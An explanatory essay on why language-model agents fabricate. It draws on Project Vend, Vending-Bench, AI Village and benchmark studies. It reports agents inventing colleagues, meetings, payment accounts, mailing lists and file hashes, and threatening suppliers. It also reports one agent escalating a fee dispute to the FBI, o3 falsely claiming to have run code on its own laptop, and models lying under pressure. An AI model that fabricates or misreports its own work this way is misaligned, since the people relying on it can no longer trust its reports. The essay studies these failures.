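# Why language-model agents fabricate in unfamiliar situations, and how embodied agents differ

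## The shopkeeping agent that invented a colleague, and the argument drawn from such cases

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task with many steps. The model writes text, software turns some of that text into actions such as sending an email or changing a price, and the results come back to the model as more text. These agents sometimes fabricate, meaning they state as fact a specific person, place, event or result that has no support in their input or in the world. Researchers mostly call this "hallucination" and sometimes "confabulation". A chatbot that fabricates misinforms its reader, but an agent may also act on what it has made up, for instance by directing customers' money to an account that does not exist.

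Researchers and critics disagree about why language-model agents fabricate in unfamiliar situations, and whether an agent with a body would be less prone to it. A common explanation starts from the fact that developers train these models on text. A well-documented case involving an office refrigerator in San Francisco helps illustrate this explanation.

### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets on top of it and an iPad for self-checkout. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius to tell it apart from Claude in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, the agent decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer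 customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic.

The experimenters gave the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it reads before anything else. They told it that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They gave it a name, an email address and the address of its "home office and main inventory". They also told it that it was a digital agent, and that "the kind humans at Andon Labs" could do physical work for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free.

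Claudius could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model.

The shop lost money. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. These were bad decisions about real things, but Claudius also made up an account on Venmo, a payment service. According to Anthropic, Claudius told customers for a time to pay into this account. Gideon Lewis-Kraus writes in *What Is Claude?*, a *New Yorker* article of February 2026, that Claudius made payments to it instead. Anthropic's version is probably the safer one because Anthropic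 ran the shop, but in both versions Claudius invented the account.

The stranger episode began on the afternoon of 31 March. Claudius wrote that it had discussed restocking plans with Sarah at Andon Labs, but Andon Labs had no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". In the overnight exchanges that followed, it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. That is the family's home address in the television cartoon *The Simpsons*.

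In Lewis-Kraus's fuller account of the exchange, Claudius had complained to Andon's management about the tone of one of its staff and wrote that it had also telephoned the firm's main office. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that the firm had no main office. In this account, Claudius responded to the correction by claiming to have visited Evergreen Terrace, another invention, which would have proved Backlund wrong had it been true.

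On the morning of 1 April, Claudius said it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reproduces a Slack message in which the agent told an employee, Connor, where it was standing and what it was wearing. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. The agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

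Claudius got out of the episode through another fabrication. After the date came up in its text, it wrote in its notes that it had met with Anthropic security and learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

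Anthropic says that it does not understand what triggered the episode and that it is not clear how the agent recovered. It concedes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For example, Claudius was talking to people over Slack but had been led to think it was using email. The system prompt may not have helped either, because it described Claudius as a shop owner with a home office, which would ordinarily mean a person. But the same prompt also included a plain statement that the agent was digital and needed humans for physical tasks, which ruled out its wearing a blazer.

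### What the agent was made of

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This process is called next-token prediction. It produced everything Claudius wrote, including the true statements about inventory and the false ones about Sarah.

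The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. Stated exactly, they reduce the average of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the text, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave to it after reading the tokens before it. The quantity is zero when the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Whether the text is true does not enter into the formula. In post-training, developers train the model further, with example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks whose results a program can check, until it behaves like an assistant. Anthropic suspects this later stage of having made Claudius so ready to hand out discounts.

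The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. The shop's full history would not have fit in it, so Claudius had tools for taking notes. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a request for it in the right format. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model calls one tool after another, based on its goal and what has happened so far. Engineers call the software around the model, with its tools, memory and instructions, the scaffold.

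An embodied agent is an animal or a robot that senses and acts through a body in continuous contact with its surroundings. If it walks to an empty shelf, it senses that the shelf is empty, even if no one has said so.

Vending-Bench was the simulated forerunner of Project Vend. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, built it to test whether agents could do a long, simple job consistently. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the vending machine's spot, orders goods by email from simulated suppliers, and directs a second agent that simulates a human or robot at the machine. At each step it reads the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and it can store unlimited notes. Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218. The one person who tried the job, working for five hours through a chat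 interface, finished with $844.

Whatever its average score, every model had runs that failed, mostly for the same small reason. A supplier's email gives an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods have arrived, tries to have the machine restocked and gets an error, because the goods arrive later in the day. Backlund and Petersson note that a human could recover easily by waiting for the next email or checking the inventory again. The agents instead tended to escalate the problem in their own writing until they treated it as an emergency. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist, declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee continued, reported it to the FBI as cybercrime. Later in that run, it wrote a purported entry in a federal crime database, with a case status. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the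 inventory once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It sent daily threats of legal action, shortening the deadline from thirty days to one second.

These runs start with an ordinary mistake about a delivery, and the agent's fabrications build on it. In one run that recovered, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped doing useful work for hundreds of messages, then resumed sales after it connected the date of an old email with its own failed attempt to restock.

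These results don't support the idea that Claudius went wrong because a long history had overloaded it. Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day on which it stopped selling. The correlation across the nine models was a weak 0.167, though nine averages are a small sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

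All these models are now old. In a 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon's founders said that current models get through the full simulated year of the successor benchmark every time, where earlier ones had broken down partway. The interview also describes real humans as "out of distribution" for simulated agents that move to the office, meaning that people behave differently from what an agent meets in the simulation. Anthropic's employees certainly behaved differently when they asked for tungsten cubes and tried to talk Claudius into misbehaving.

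### The argument, premise by premise

The explanation that critics draw from such cases can take the form of five steps.

1. Developers train the model to predict text.
2. Predicting text gives the model no causal, physical or social grounding.
3. Where the training data hold no analogue of the present situation, only plausibility constrains what the model writes.
4. The agent therefore fabricates, filling the gap with specific content that sounds right.
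5. The world would correct an embodied agent in the same position.

In the second premise, grounding means whatever connects an agent's words or internal states to the things they are about, so that they can be checked against the world and found wrong. Causal grounding is knowledge of what would change if one acted, beyond what usually occurs together. An agent that understood the causes and effects of deliveries would know that an instruction to restock cannot succeed until the goods are in the building. Physical grounding is a connection through the senses and bodily action, which lets a shopkeeper look down and see that he is not wearing a tie. Social grounding is shared and checked knowledge of who particular people are, what they have agreed to and who is responsible for it. Finding out whether Andon Labs employs a Sarah requires this kind of knowledge, because general knowledge about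 supply companies cannot settle it.

The third premise depends on the idea of a training analogue, which is material in the training data similar enough to the present situation for its patterns to give the right continuation. People have written a great many messages in which a shop owner quarrels with a supplier, and the owner has usually spoken to a named person and signed a contract at a street address. By the spring of 2025, far fewer texts came from software in Claudius's position, in charge of a refrigerator and just told by its supplier that a conversation never happened. The argument would be that the model continued the text it had patterns for, and so produced a named contact, a contract signing and an address that appears all over the internet. This is a reconstruction. Nobody has traced the episode inside the model, and Anthropic does not offer this as the cause.

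An agent with no relevant information could abstain by writing "I don't know", asking somebody, or stopping. Claudius could ask Andon Labs questions at no charge. The argument therefore needs a step between its third and fourth premises to explain why the model makes something up instead. Statistics and the way developers score guesses are part of the explanation.

The fifth premise compares language-model agents with embodied ones, and the first four do not depend on it. Someone might accept that text prediction leads to fabrication and still doubt that a body would help. The premise allows that embodied agents make mistakes, and concerns what happens afterwards. An embodied agent acts, senses the result and adjusts, in what engineers call a feedback loop. A man who set out for 742 Evergreen Terrace to sign a contract would eventually find that there was no building to enter. Claudius could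 write that it had already been there, and the only consequence was that a person typed a reply.

### Who holds it, and who objects

The argument in this form is a composite. Its best-known advocate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, defends versions of the first four steps. In his May 2025 essay *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus likens a model's output to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill the blanks in a ready-made sentence. In his account, the model fills the blanks for a person's nationality, profession and claim to fame with words that often occur near the rest of the sentence. His example is the actor Harry Shearer. Google's AI-written search summary called Shearer British, though he was born in Los Angeles, and named his character in the film *This Is Spinal Tap* as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. Marcus's explanation for the nationality error is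 that many entertainers are British, so "British" often follows phrases that describe entertainers. The correct facts were on Shearer's Wikipedia page, and Marcus takes the failure to consult it as a sign that such systems mimic what people write without checking any of it.

About a month later, Marcus argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models lack a world model, which he defines as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities in some slice of the world. One example is a chess program's record of which piece is on which square. He also uses chess to illustrate the third premise. Language models play the opening moves decently because games and manuals repeat those moves so often. By the middle of the game, the possible positions run into the billions, memorised sequences no longer fit, and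 the models begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but a reader sent him a game in which it had made that move.

The essay came out within days of Anthropic's report, and Marcus applied his diagnosis to it. "The system had no model", he wrote of Claudius, which had no representation of what it wore or of the fact that it could not wear clothes. His remedy is explicit records that a program can look up and revise, such as a database that links authors to the books they really wrote, and it does not involve a body. He regards web search as only a partial substitute. He comes closest to the fifth premise when he admires ants, which keep a running estimate of their position as they wander and so can walk straight home.

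A version of the fifth premise appears in a different source, Big Think's *Why free will is required for true artificial intelligence* (October 2023), an excerpt from Kevin Mitchell's book *Free Agents* (2023). Big Think lists Mitchell as a neurogeneticist and associate professor at Trinity College Dublin. He observes that even sophisticated generative systems perform poorly in novel scenarios that their training data do not represent. They may have learned that Y often follows X without learning whether X causes Y, just as night follows day without day causing it. The only way to find out is to intervene by preventing X and seeing whether Y still happens. Mitchell concludes that general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data passively, and that a system may have to be embodied in some way to develop it.

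Mitchell's account differs from the argument above in two ways. He writes about intelligence in general and does not discuss fabrication, so others have to supply the link between missing causal knowledge and invented colleagues. He also uses "embodied" broadly, to include software that acts in a simulated environment as well as robots. Claudius is hard to classify under that definition, because it had no body but did act on the world and get results back, though only as text.

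Defenders of tool use argue that an agent that can look things up and check the results of its actions has some connection with the world, and that better tools should narrow whatever gap remains. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own shop, attributing many of Claudius's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop traded better with newer models, more tools and compulsory checks.

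The other main counterargument, against the second premise, is that a model may come to represent the world its training text describes, because doing so helps to predict the text, or that developers can attach a separate world model to it. Marcus himself mentions a 2023 result in which researchers reported that a network playing the board game Othello kept track of the board, though he knows of nothing comparable for richer settings. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that even people have world models in any strict sense. He thinks they have messy habits of thought that at best approximate one. If he is right, a ridiculous mistake by a language model could mean that its approximation is worse than ours, and need not mean that it lacks a separate faculty that we have.

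## Fabrication told apart from error, lying, role-play and useful improvisation

The five-step argument is meant to explain fabrication, so only cases of fabrication can count as evidence for or against it. Claudius also sold tungsten cubes at a loss and threatened its supplier, but neither act was a fabrication.

Fabrication is specific content stated as fact with no support in the agent's input or in the world. A claim that the agent marks as a guess or a story does not count, and "Someone at Andon Labs probably knows" is too vague to qualify. If Claudius really had discussed restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, its statement would have been true and therefore not a fabrication, even if the model had produced her name by luck. The definition doesn't specify what happened inside the model, so a fabrication can also be a lie or role-play.

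### Four things people mistake for fabrication

A wrong inference starts from real evidence. Some Vending-Bench agents, for example, read a delivery date in an email and wrongly assumed that the goods had arrived that morning. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a case that is harder to classify, from a long-running project in which models from several developers pursue open-ended goals together. Some of the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and emailed charities about it. One charity, Heifer International, turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer must have reviewed the tool because it had replied, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. This began as a bad inference, since a reply is weak evidence that somebody looked at the tool. But Claude Haiku 4.5 later wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool,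 for which there was no evidence.

To lie, a speaker must have some representation of the truth and aim to make the listener believe something else. Anthropic's alignment researchers use a looser test, under which a model lies when it generates statements that it believes to be false. A speaker can be honest and wrong on either test, so *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The larger models it tested were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. Language models can therefore lie, and some fabrications may be lies. But an agent can also lie without inventing anything, as when a shop's agent has read that the maker recalled a product and tells a customer that there was no recall.

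Claude Opus 4.1's claims about the charity Heifer are a borderline case of lying. Its memory contained both Heifer's rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof". The model then wrote in dozens of emails that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. AI Village looked through the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that such models write out before they answer, and found no stated intention to deceive. It called the behaviour "doublethink". That label seems fair on the evidence, although a written chain of thought may leave out some of what led to the answer.

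In role-play, a speaker talks as a character and the listener knows it. When a user asks a chatbot to be a medieval innkeeper, the innkeeper's ale is not a fabrication, because nobody has stated as fact that it exists. By contrast, Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the people behind a channel called Wanderbots that it had been following them "for years". A human publicist might well write that, but the recipients had not agreed to any fiction, so this false statement of fact was a fabrication, whatever role the model was filling.

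Useful improvisation also goes beyond what anyone has supplied, but it works when tried. For example, someone without a screwdriver tries a coin, and it turns the screw. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) relays a stranger case from Adrian Holovaty of the music service Soundslice. ChatGPT's answers had falsely described Soundslice's sheet-music scanner as able to import guitar tablature typed as plain text, and so many people tried this that the company built the feature. The claim was a fabrication when ChatGPT produced it, even though the company later made it true. The case does suggest that the process behind fabrications can also produce good ideas, provided someone treats them as ideas rather than facts.

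### When an action counts as hallucinated

Agents act as well as talk, and an action can rest on something invented without stating it. Researchers at Berkeley, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, call an action hallucinated if it is unfaithful to one of three parts of the text in front of the agent:

- the task instructions, for example when the agent pursues a goal that the user never gave it
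- the history of the interaction, for example when it repeats a step it has already completed
- its current observations, for example when it clicks a button that is not on the page.

Wrong actions are those that fail or work badly, and hallucinated actions are a subset of them. An agent that opens the wrong page in unfamiliar software has made an ordinary mistake, while one that clicks a button not shown on its screen has hallucinated.

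This notion does not quite match fabrication. An agent that repeats a finished step is unfaithful to the history but need not have invented any person, place or event. A chatbot that gets an actor's birthplace wrong, meanwhile, may contradict nothing in its context. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses two older terms for this distinction, calling hallucinations intrinsic if they contradict the prompt and extrinsic if they contradict the training data or the outside world. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination is a model miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which is an error in the terms used here.

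To build the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, including a simulated office, simulated websites and software repositories. They looked for situations that repeatedly led to hallucinated actions and saved a snapshot of the agent's text just before the decision. They kept only snapshots that contained enough evidence for a correct choice, and used a language model, o4-mini, to write variations on some of them. Each tested model produced one next action from a snapshot, and o4-mini judged whether that action was faithful, hallucinated or somewhere in between.

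In one snapshot, the agent is trying to get a meeting's attendance list. A colleague, Huang Jie, asks which department organised the meeting, and nothing in the agent's input gives the answer. Given this same input, DeepSeek-chat fabricated an answer, saying it was the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained and asked its user.

The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots in which the judge found a clear hallucination. The table below gives this rate, in per cent, for five of the thirteen models.

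| Model | All settings | Question outside the task | Goal that cannot be reached | Pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.0 | 37.1 | 45.7 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.8 | 32.8 | 41.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 32.3 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2 | 45.3 | 55.7 | 0.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran Anthropic's shop. Impossible goals were the hardest setting for most models, with rates from 35 to 65 per cent across all thirteen models. An agent that must fill in a field missing from a form tends to act as if the field were there.

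These figures do not measure how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose troublesome situations. The judge agreed with human annotators only about 76 per cent of the time on 160 samples, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. But every snapshot held the evidence the agent needed, so an agent can fabricate even when its own input shows that something is missing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on open-ended conversation encourages models to fill gaps by guessing, but they did not test this.

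### How an invention gets into an agent's memory

A survey, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, sorts the failures by where they occur in the agent's loop. It describes an agent as holding a belief state bₜ, its picture of the situation at step t. The agent makes a plan from that picture and its goal, turns the plan into an action aₜ, receives a reward or other feedback rₜ and an observation oₜ₊₁, and writes to its memory mₜ₊₁. Then it updates its beliefs:

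bₜ₊₁ = L(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where L stands for whatever rule the agent uses to combine these. Hallucinations can enter during reasoning, execution, perception or memorisation, and in groups of agents also during communication. Lin and colleagues count both "fictitious" and "erroneous" operations as hallucinations, so their scheme is little help in telling fabrication from error. It is more useful for showing how a fabrication lasts. Memory is one of the inputs to the next belief state, and the formula does not distinguish an entry that records an observation from one the model made up. An invention at step t can therefore come back at step t + 1 as evidence.

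The journalist Evan Ratliff ran into this at his start-up, HurumoAI. He told Scientific American that every co-founder and employee except him was an AI agent. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All In on AI Workers Chaos Ensues* reports that the agents were developing an app called Sloth Surf and kept inventing project milestones. The chief technology officer, an agent named Ash, would mention user testing that had not taken place, and this would be stored in its memory. R&D World adds that another agent, Kyle, invented a Stanford degree for itself and claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Ratliff estimated that "10% of the stuff they tell me is completely made up". That figure is his impression, not a measurement, but he describes the same mechanism as the formula, in which an agent makes something up and later recalls it as true.

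The same thing happened to a whole group of agents in the AI Village. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 said they had a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist. o3 told a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up, and Sonnet created an empty file with the number 93 in its name. All four agents searched for the contacts for four days, while several humans told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. The false entry had by then spread through the agents' memories, and a human's correction was one more piece of text to weigh against it. AI Digest also records that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the absent files. A hash is computed from a file's contents, so those were fabrications too.

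Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment, and its stories do not yield reliable rates, but they do show that agents behave differently. In about two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained false claims, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful. Developers trained all these models to predict text, so this training alone cannot explain the difference.

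### Work that never took place, and the character who did it

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported on its tests of a pre-release version of o3. The testers gave the model no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it gave a number that it said was prime and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 said it had made a mistake copying the result. In other conversations it said it had done the computation on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT. Unlike Claudius, which had invented a colleague, o3 invented a process and then defended it with further inventions.

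Transluce pointed out that models in this series cannot see their reasoning from earlier turns. When asked how it found an answer, o3 therefore had no record to consult, and it may have filled that gap in its knowledge with a plausible account. Training may also have rewarded answers that looked as if somebody had checked them, which would have encouraged the model to write "I ran it" whether or not it was true. Neither explanation accounts well for o3's claim to own a laptop.

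The persona account explains the laptop claim better. A chat model continues a transcript in which a user and an assistant take turns. In post-training, developers shape how the assistant character behaves, but they cannot settle every detail of its life, and very little was written about such assistants before they existed. Where the character is underspecified, the model draws on what people write about themselves, including their laptops, weekends and colleagues. o3 has also told users that it spent a weekend reading documents they had only just sent. This would be pointless as a lie, since no user would believe it and o3 would gain nothing if one did, but it is an ordinary remark for a person given the same job. The laptop claim is less clearly pointless as a lie, because a user who believed it would also trust the answer more.

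The Village emails look similar. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented usage figures for a puzzle game, the only trace of this in its chain of thought was a note to include "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Promotional emails contain such figures, so it added some.

The persona account requires only that the model continue the transcript as a certain sort of speaker would. The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Willison (2025) quotes, would object to any talk of a character because he sees language models as "voice without person", but the account doesn't require a person behind the text.

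### Hallucination, confabulation or guess

People disagree about what to call these outputs partly because they disagree about what causes them. "Hallucination" is the usual word, but it is loose. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, applies it to plausible outputs that contain "fabricated or inaccurate information", which includes ordinary mistakes. The word also suggests a disorder of perception, but a model that names a non-existent colleague has not misperceived anyone.

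Scott Alexander dislikes the word "hallucination" for a different reason. He thinks it makes AI systems seem crazy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he compares them to a student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin and writes "Thomas Edison" because the guess has a small chance of earning a point. Most people would be too embarrassed to build a whole essay on such a guess and cite an invented historian, but a model has no embarrassment to stop it, and training has rewarded it for guessing. Alexander first meant to call the outputs lies, because researchers have found internal signs of deception in models as they hallucinate. His friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model has no better answer and is giving its real best guess.

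Many of his readers preferred "confabulation". One of them, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, quoted the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who define it as "honest lying", in which a patient says plainly false things without intending to deceive and may insist on them when confronted. The same reader cited Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients, in whom one half of the brain made up reasons for what the other half had done. Other readers thought the word too charitable, or denied that a model has beliefs to be honest about. Another proposed "bullshitting", as when a student writes something that merely looks like an answer.

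"Guess" fits DeepSeek-chat's reply to Huang Jie, because the question had a right answer and the model named a likely one. The word is a poor fit for o3's claim to have used a laptop, because a pupil who writes "Edison" might be right, but a program without a laptop cannot have used one. "Confabulation" fits best where an agent explains its own past conduct, as o3 did with its copying slip. "Fabrication", as defined above, covers all of these cases because the definition doesn't specify a cause.

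### The Sarah episode, step by step

Claudius's two days of confusion included several of these at once. Missing knowledge explains a fabrication well when the agent had no access to the right answer and invented something to fill the gap. Role-play explains it better when the right answer was in the agent's own text and the agent invented what a human in its position would have said.

| What Claudius did | What it was | Better explanation |
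|---|---|---|
| Reported a talk with Sarah about restocking | Fabrication of a person and an event | Missing knowledge for the name; unclear for the talk |
| Threatened to find another restocking service | A threat, with no false statement of fact | Role-play |
| Claimed to have telephoned the main office | Fabrication of an event | Role-play |
| Claimed to have signed a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace | Fabrication of an event, at a fictional address | Role-play |
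| Said it was wearing a blazer and tie | Fabrication that contradicted its instructions | Role-play |
| Emailed Anthropic's security staff | Real action, based on the earlier inventions | Neither by itself |
| Noted a meeting with security about an April Fool's joke | Fabrication, and confabulation in the clinical sense | Missing knowledge, though role-play also fits |

Claudius may never have seen a list of Andon Labs' staff, so it may not have known that no Sarah worked there. But an agent that does not know who a firm's employees are can still tell that it has not talked to one, unless the relevant messages have dropped out of its context. Claudius may also have misremembered a real conversation, in which case the episode began with an error.

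The telephone call, the visit and the blazer are different, because no information was missing. The system prompt identified Claudius as digital, but it also gave Claudius the role of a business owner, and the model wrote what a human owner might write to a supplier who doubted his word. Lying is an unlikely explanation, because the claims were absurd to everyone who read them and no published record shows an aim to deceive.

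The role-play explanation is too flexible, since almost anything a person might say can count as playing a person. An experiment could still distinguish it from missing knowledge. If the agent invented Sarah because it lacked knowledge, giving it a staff list should stop it from doing so. If it was role-playing, it would probably claim a conversation with someone on the list instead, and deleting the "home office" from the prompt should help more than the list would. Anthropic's account of the episode includes no such test.

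If the table is right, the argument's third premise needs care, because in the most bizarre steps the model had plenty of material to draw on, but it was about the wrong kind of shopkeeper.

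## What it means for a situation to have no analogue in the training data

The argument's third premise concerns situations with no analogue in the training data. But a situation can be new to a model in several ways, and a model that handles one kind of novelty well may handle another badly. Researchers have tested several kinds separately since 2023, and some of the early results do not hold for newer models.

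### Four kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example | How an agent could get it right |
|---|---|---|
| A fact of a familiar kind | A birthday that no text records | Look it up or ask |
| A combination of familiar parts | Holding a hot cup with a plant pot | Reason from what the parts are like |
| A rule in a familiar task | Adding numbers in base 9 | Apply the stated rule instead of the usual one |
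| All the rules of an environment | A game without instructions | Try actions and watch what happens |

When a fact is missing, the agent has nothing to reason from. It may have read millions of birthdays, but if no text gives a particular person's birthday, it can only look it up, ask or abstain. The theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* covers a similar case, facts that appear only once in the training data. Whether Andon Labs employs someone named Sarah is also a fact of a familiar kind. With a new combination, a changed rule or an unknown environment, the agent already has what it needs or can get it by trying things, so it does not have to guess blindly.

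Real situations mix these kinds. Claudius did not know everything about Andon Labs' staff, and it was also a new combination of two familiar things, a shop owner and a computer program.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and what a model has seen

A language model that does no extra reasoning when it answers can only memorise and interpolate, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles. Interpolation means estimating a value between known examples, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. If a school nurse measures children aged four to ten and draws a straight line through their heights, the line gives a good estimate for a child of seven, but extending it to age thirty gives a height of more than two and a half metres.

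In the strict mathematical sense, a new point x is an interpolation if it is a weighted average of the known points:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

where no weight λᵢ is negative and the weights add up to one. This works well for ages. A text, however, has thousands of measurable features, and almost any new text will be extreme in some combination of them. By the strict definition even a routine email is an extrapolation.

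So people who say that models only interpolate must mean, more loosely, that models do well when a new text resembles old ones in the ways that matter for the right continuation. Which similarities matter varies from case to case. Claudius's messages to its supplier resembled a vast number of business emails in vocabulary and purpose, but programs wrote very few of those emails.

Even if researchers agreed on a measure of similarity, outsiders could rarely apply it, because developers seldom publish their training data and it contains more text than anyone could read. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that test questions leak into text collected from the web, and that larger models are better able to memorise them.

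Even if a test's puzzles are kept secret, the training data may contain very similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's earlier puzzles use coloured grids, which models receive as arrays of digits. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The puzzles do assign those colours to those digits, but the prompt had given neither the colours nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many such puzzles. It adds that a developer can have a model generate more puzzles of the same type, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over.

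### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Wu and colleagues took tasks that models did well and changed one of the background conditions. They write a task as a function f_w, which turns an input x into an output y under conditions w. For addition, w includes the number base. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62, while in base 9 it is 63, because the carry happens at nine instead of ten. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that had learned addition in general should do about equally well in both.

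There were eleven such tasks. In one, models worked with a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. In another, they judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. A model might fail simply because it had not understood the new condition, so Wu and colleagues checked this with an easier question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

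GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. They seem to have learned partly general procedures and partly habits tied to the usual conditions. The altered conditions probably appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues say that base 9 is not a new idea and that they do not guarantee it was absent from that data. They measured how performance falls when a condition is rarer.

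McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found a similar weakness when the rule stayed the same and only the probability of the right answer changed. They asked GPT-4 to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words, but only 13 per cent when they were unlikely ones. Probability should make no difference, since the cipher fully determines the answer. In a simpler task, reversing the order of a list of words, accuracy fell from 97 per cent when the answer was likely to 53 per cent when it was unlikely.

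One example looks very much like a fabrication. The original message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded it perfectly when the letters had been shifted by 13, which is common on the internet. When they had been shifted by 12, which is more than a hundred times rarer there, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This is good English and starts with the right letter, but almost nothing else in it comes from the input.

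McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to fail, so their figures do not describe ordinary use. The models are also three years old. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed that models which reason at length before answering could solve puzzles that earlier models could not. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as the first real sign of reasoning about unfamiliar problems in such systems, though it says they still need to know a lot about the subject.

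### New uses for familiar objects

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) tested new combinations of familiar parts by asking people and models how to reach a goal without the usual tool. For example, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices are a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but does not help; a plant pot, which would work; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. A second version of the test asked only which object goes best with the sleeve.

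Children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85.2 per cent of the time and adults 95.7 per cent. The language models were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at finding the one that would work. They tended to choose the coffee lid. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from existing text may not be enough for this kind of invention.

Later results have undermined that conclusion. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, report that in the same line of work GPT-4 scored 75.9 per cent and GPT-3.5 58.9 per cent. They point out that GPT-4's score was closer to the children's than the children's was to the adults', yet nobody had concluded that children cannot invent uses for tools.

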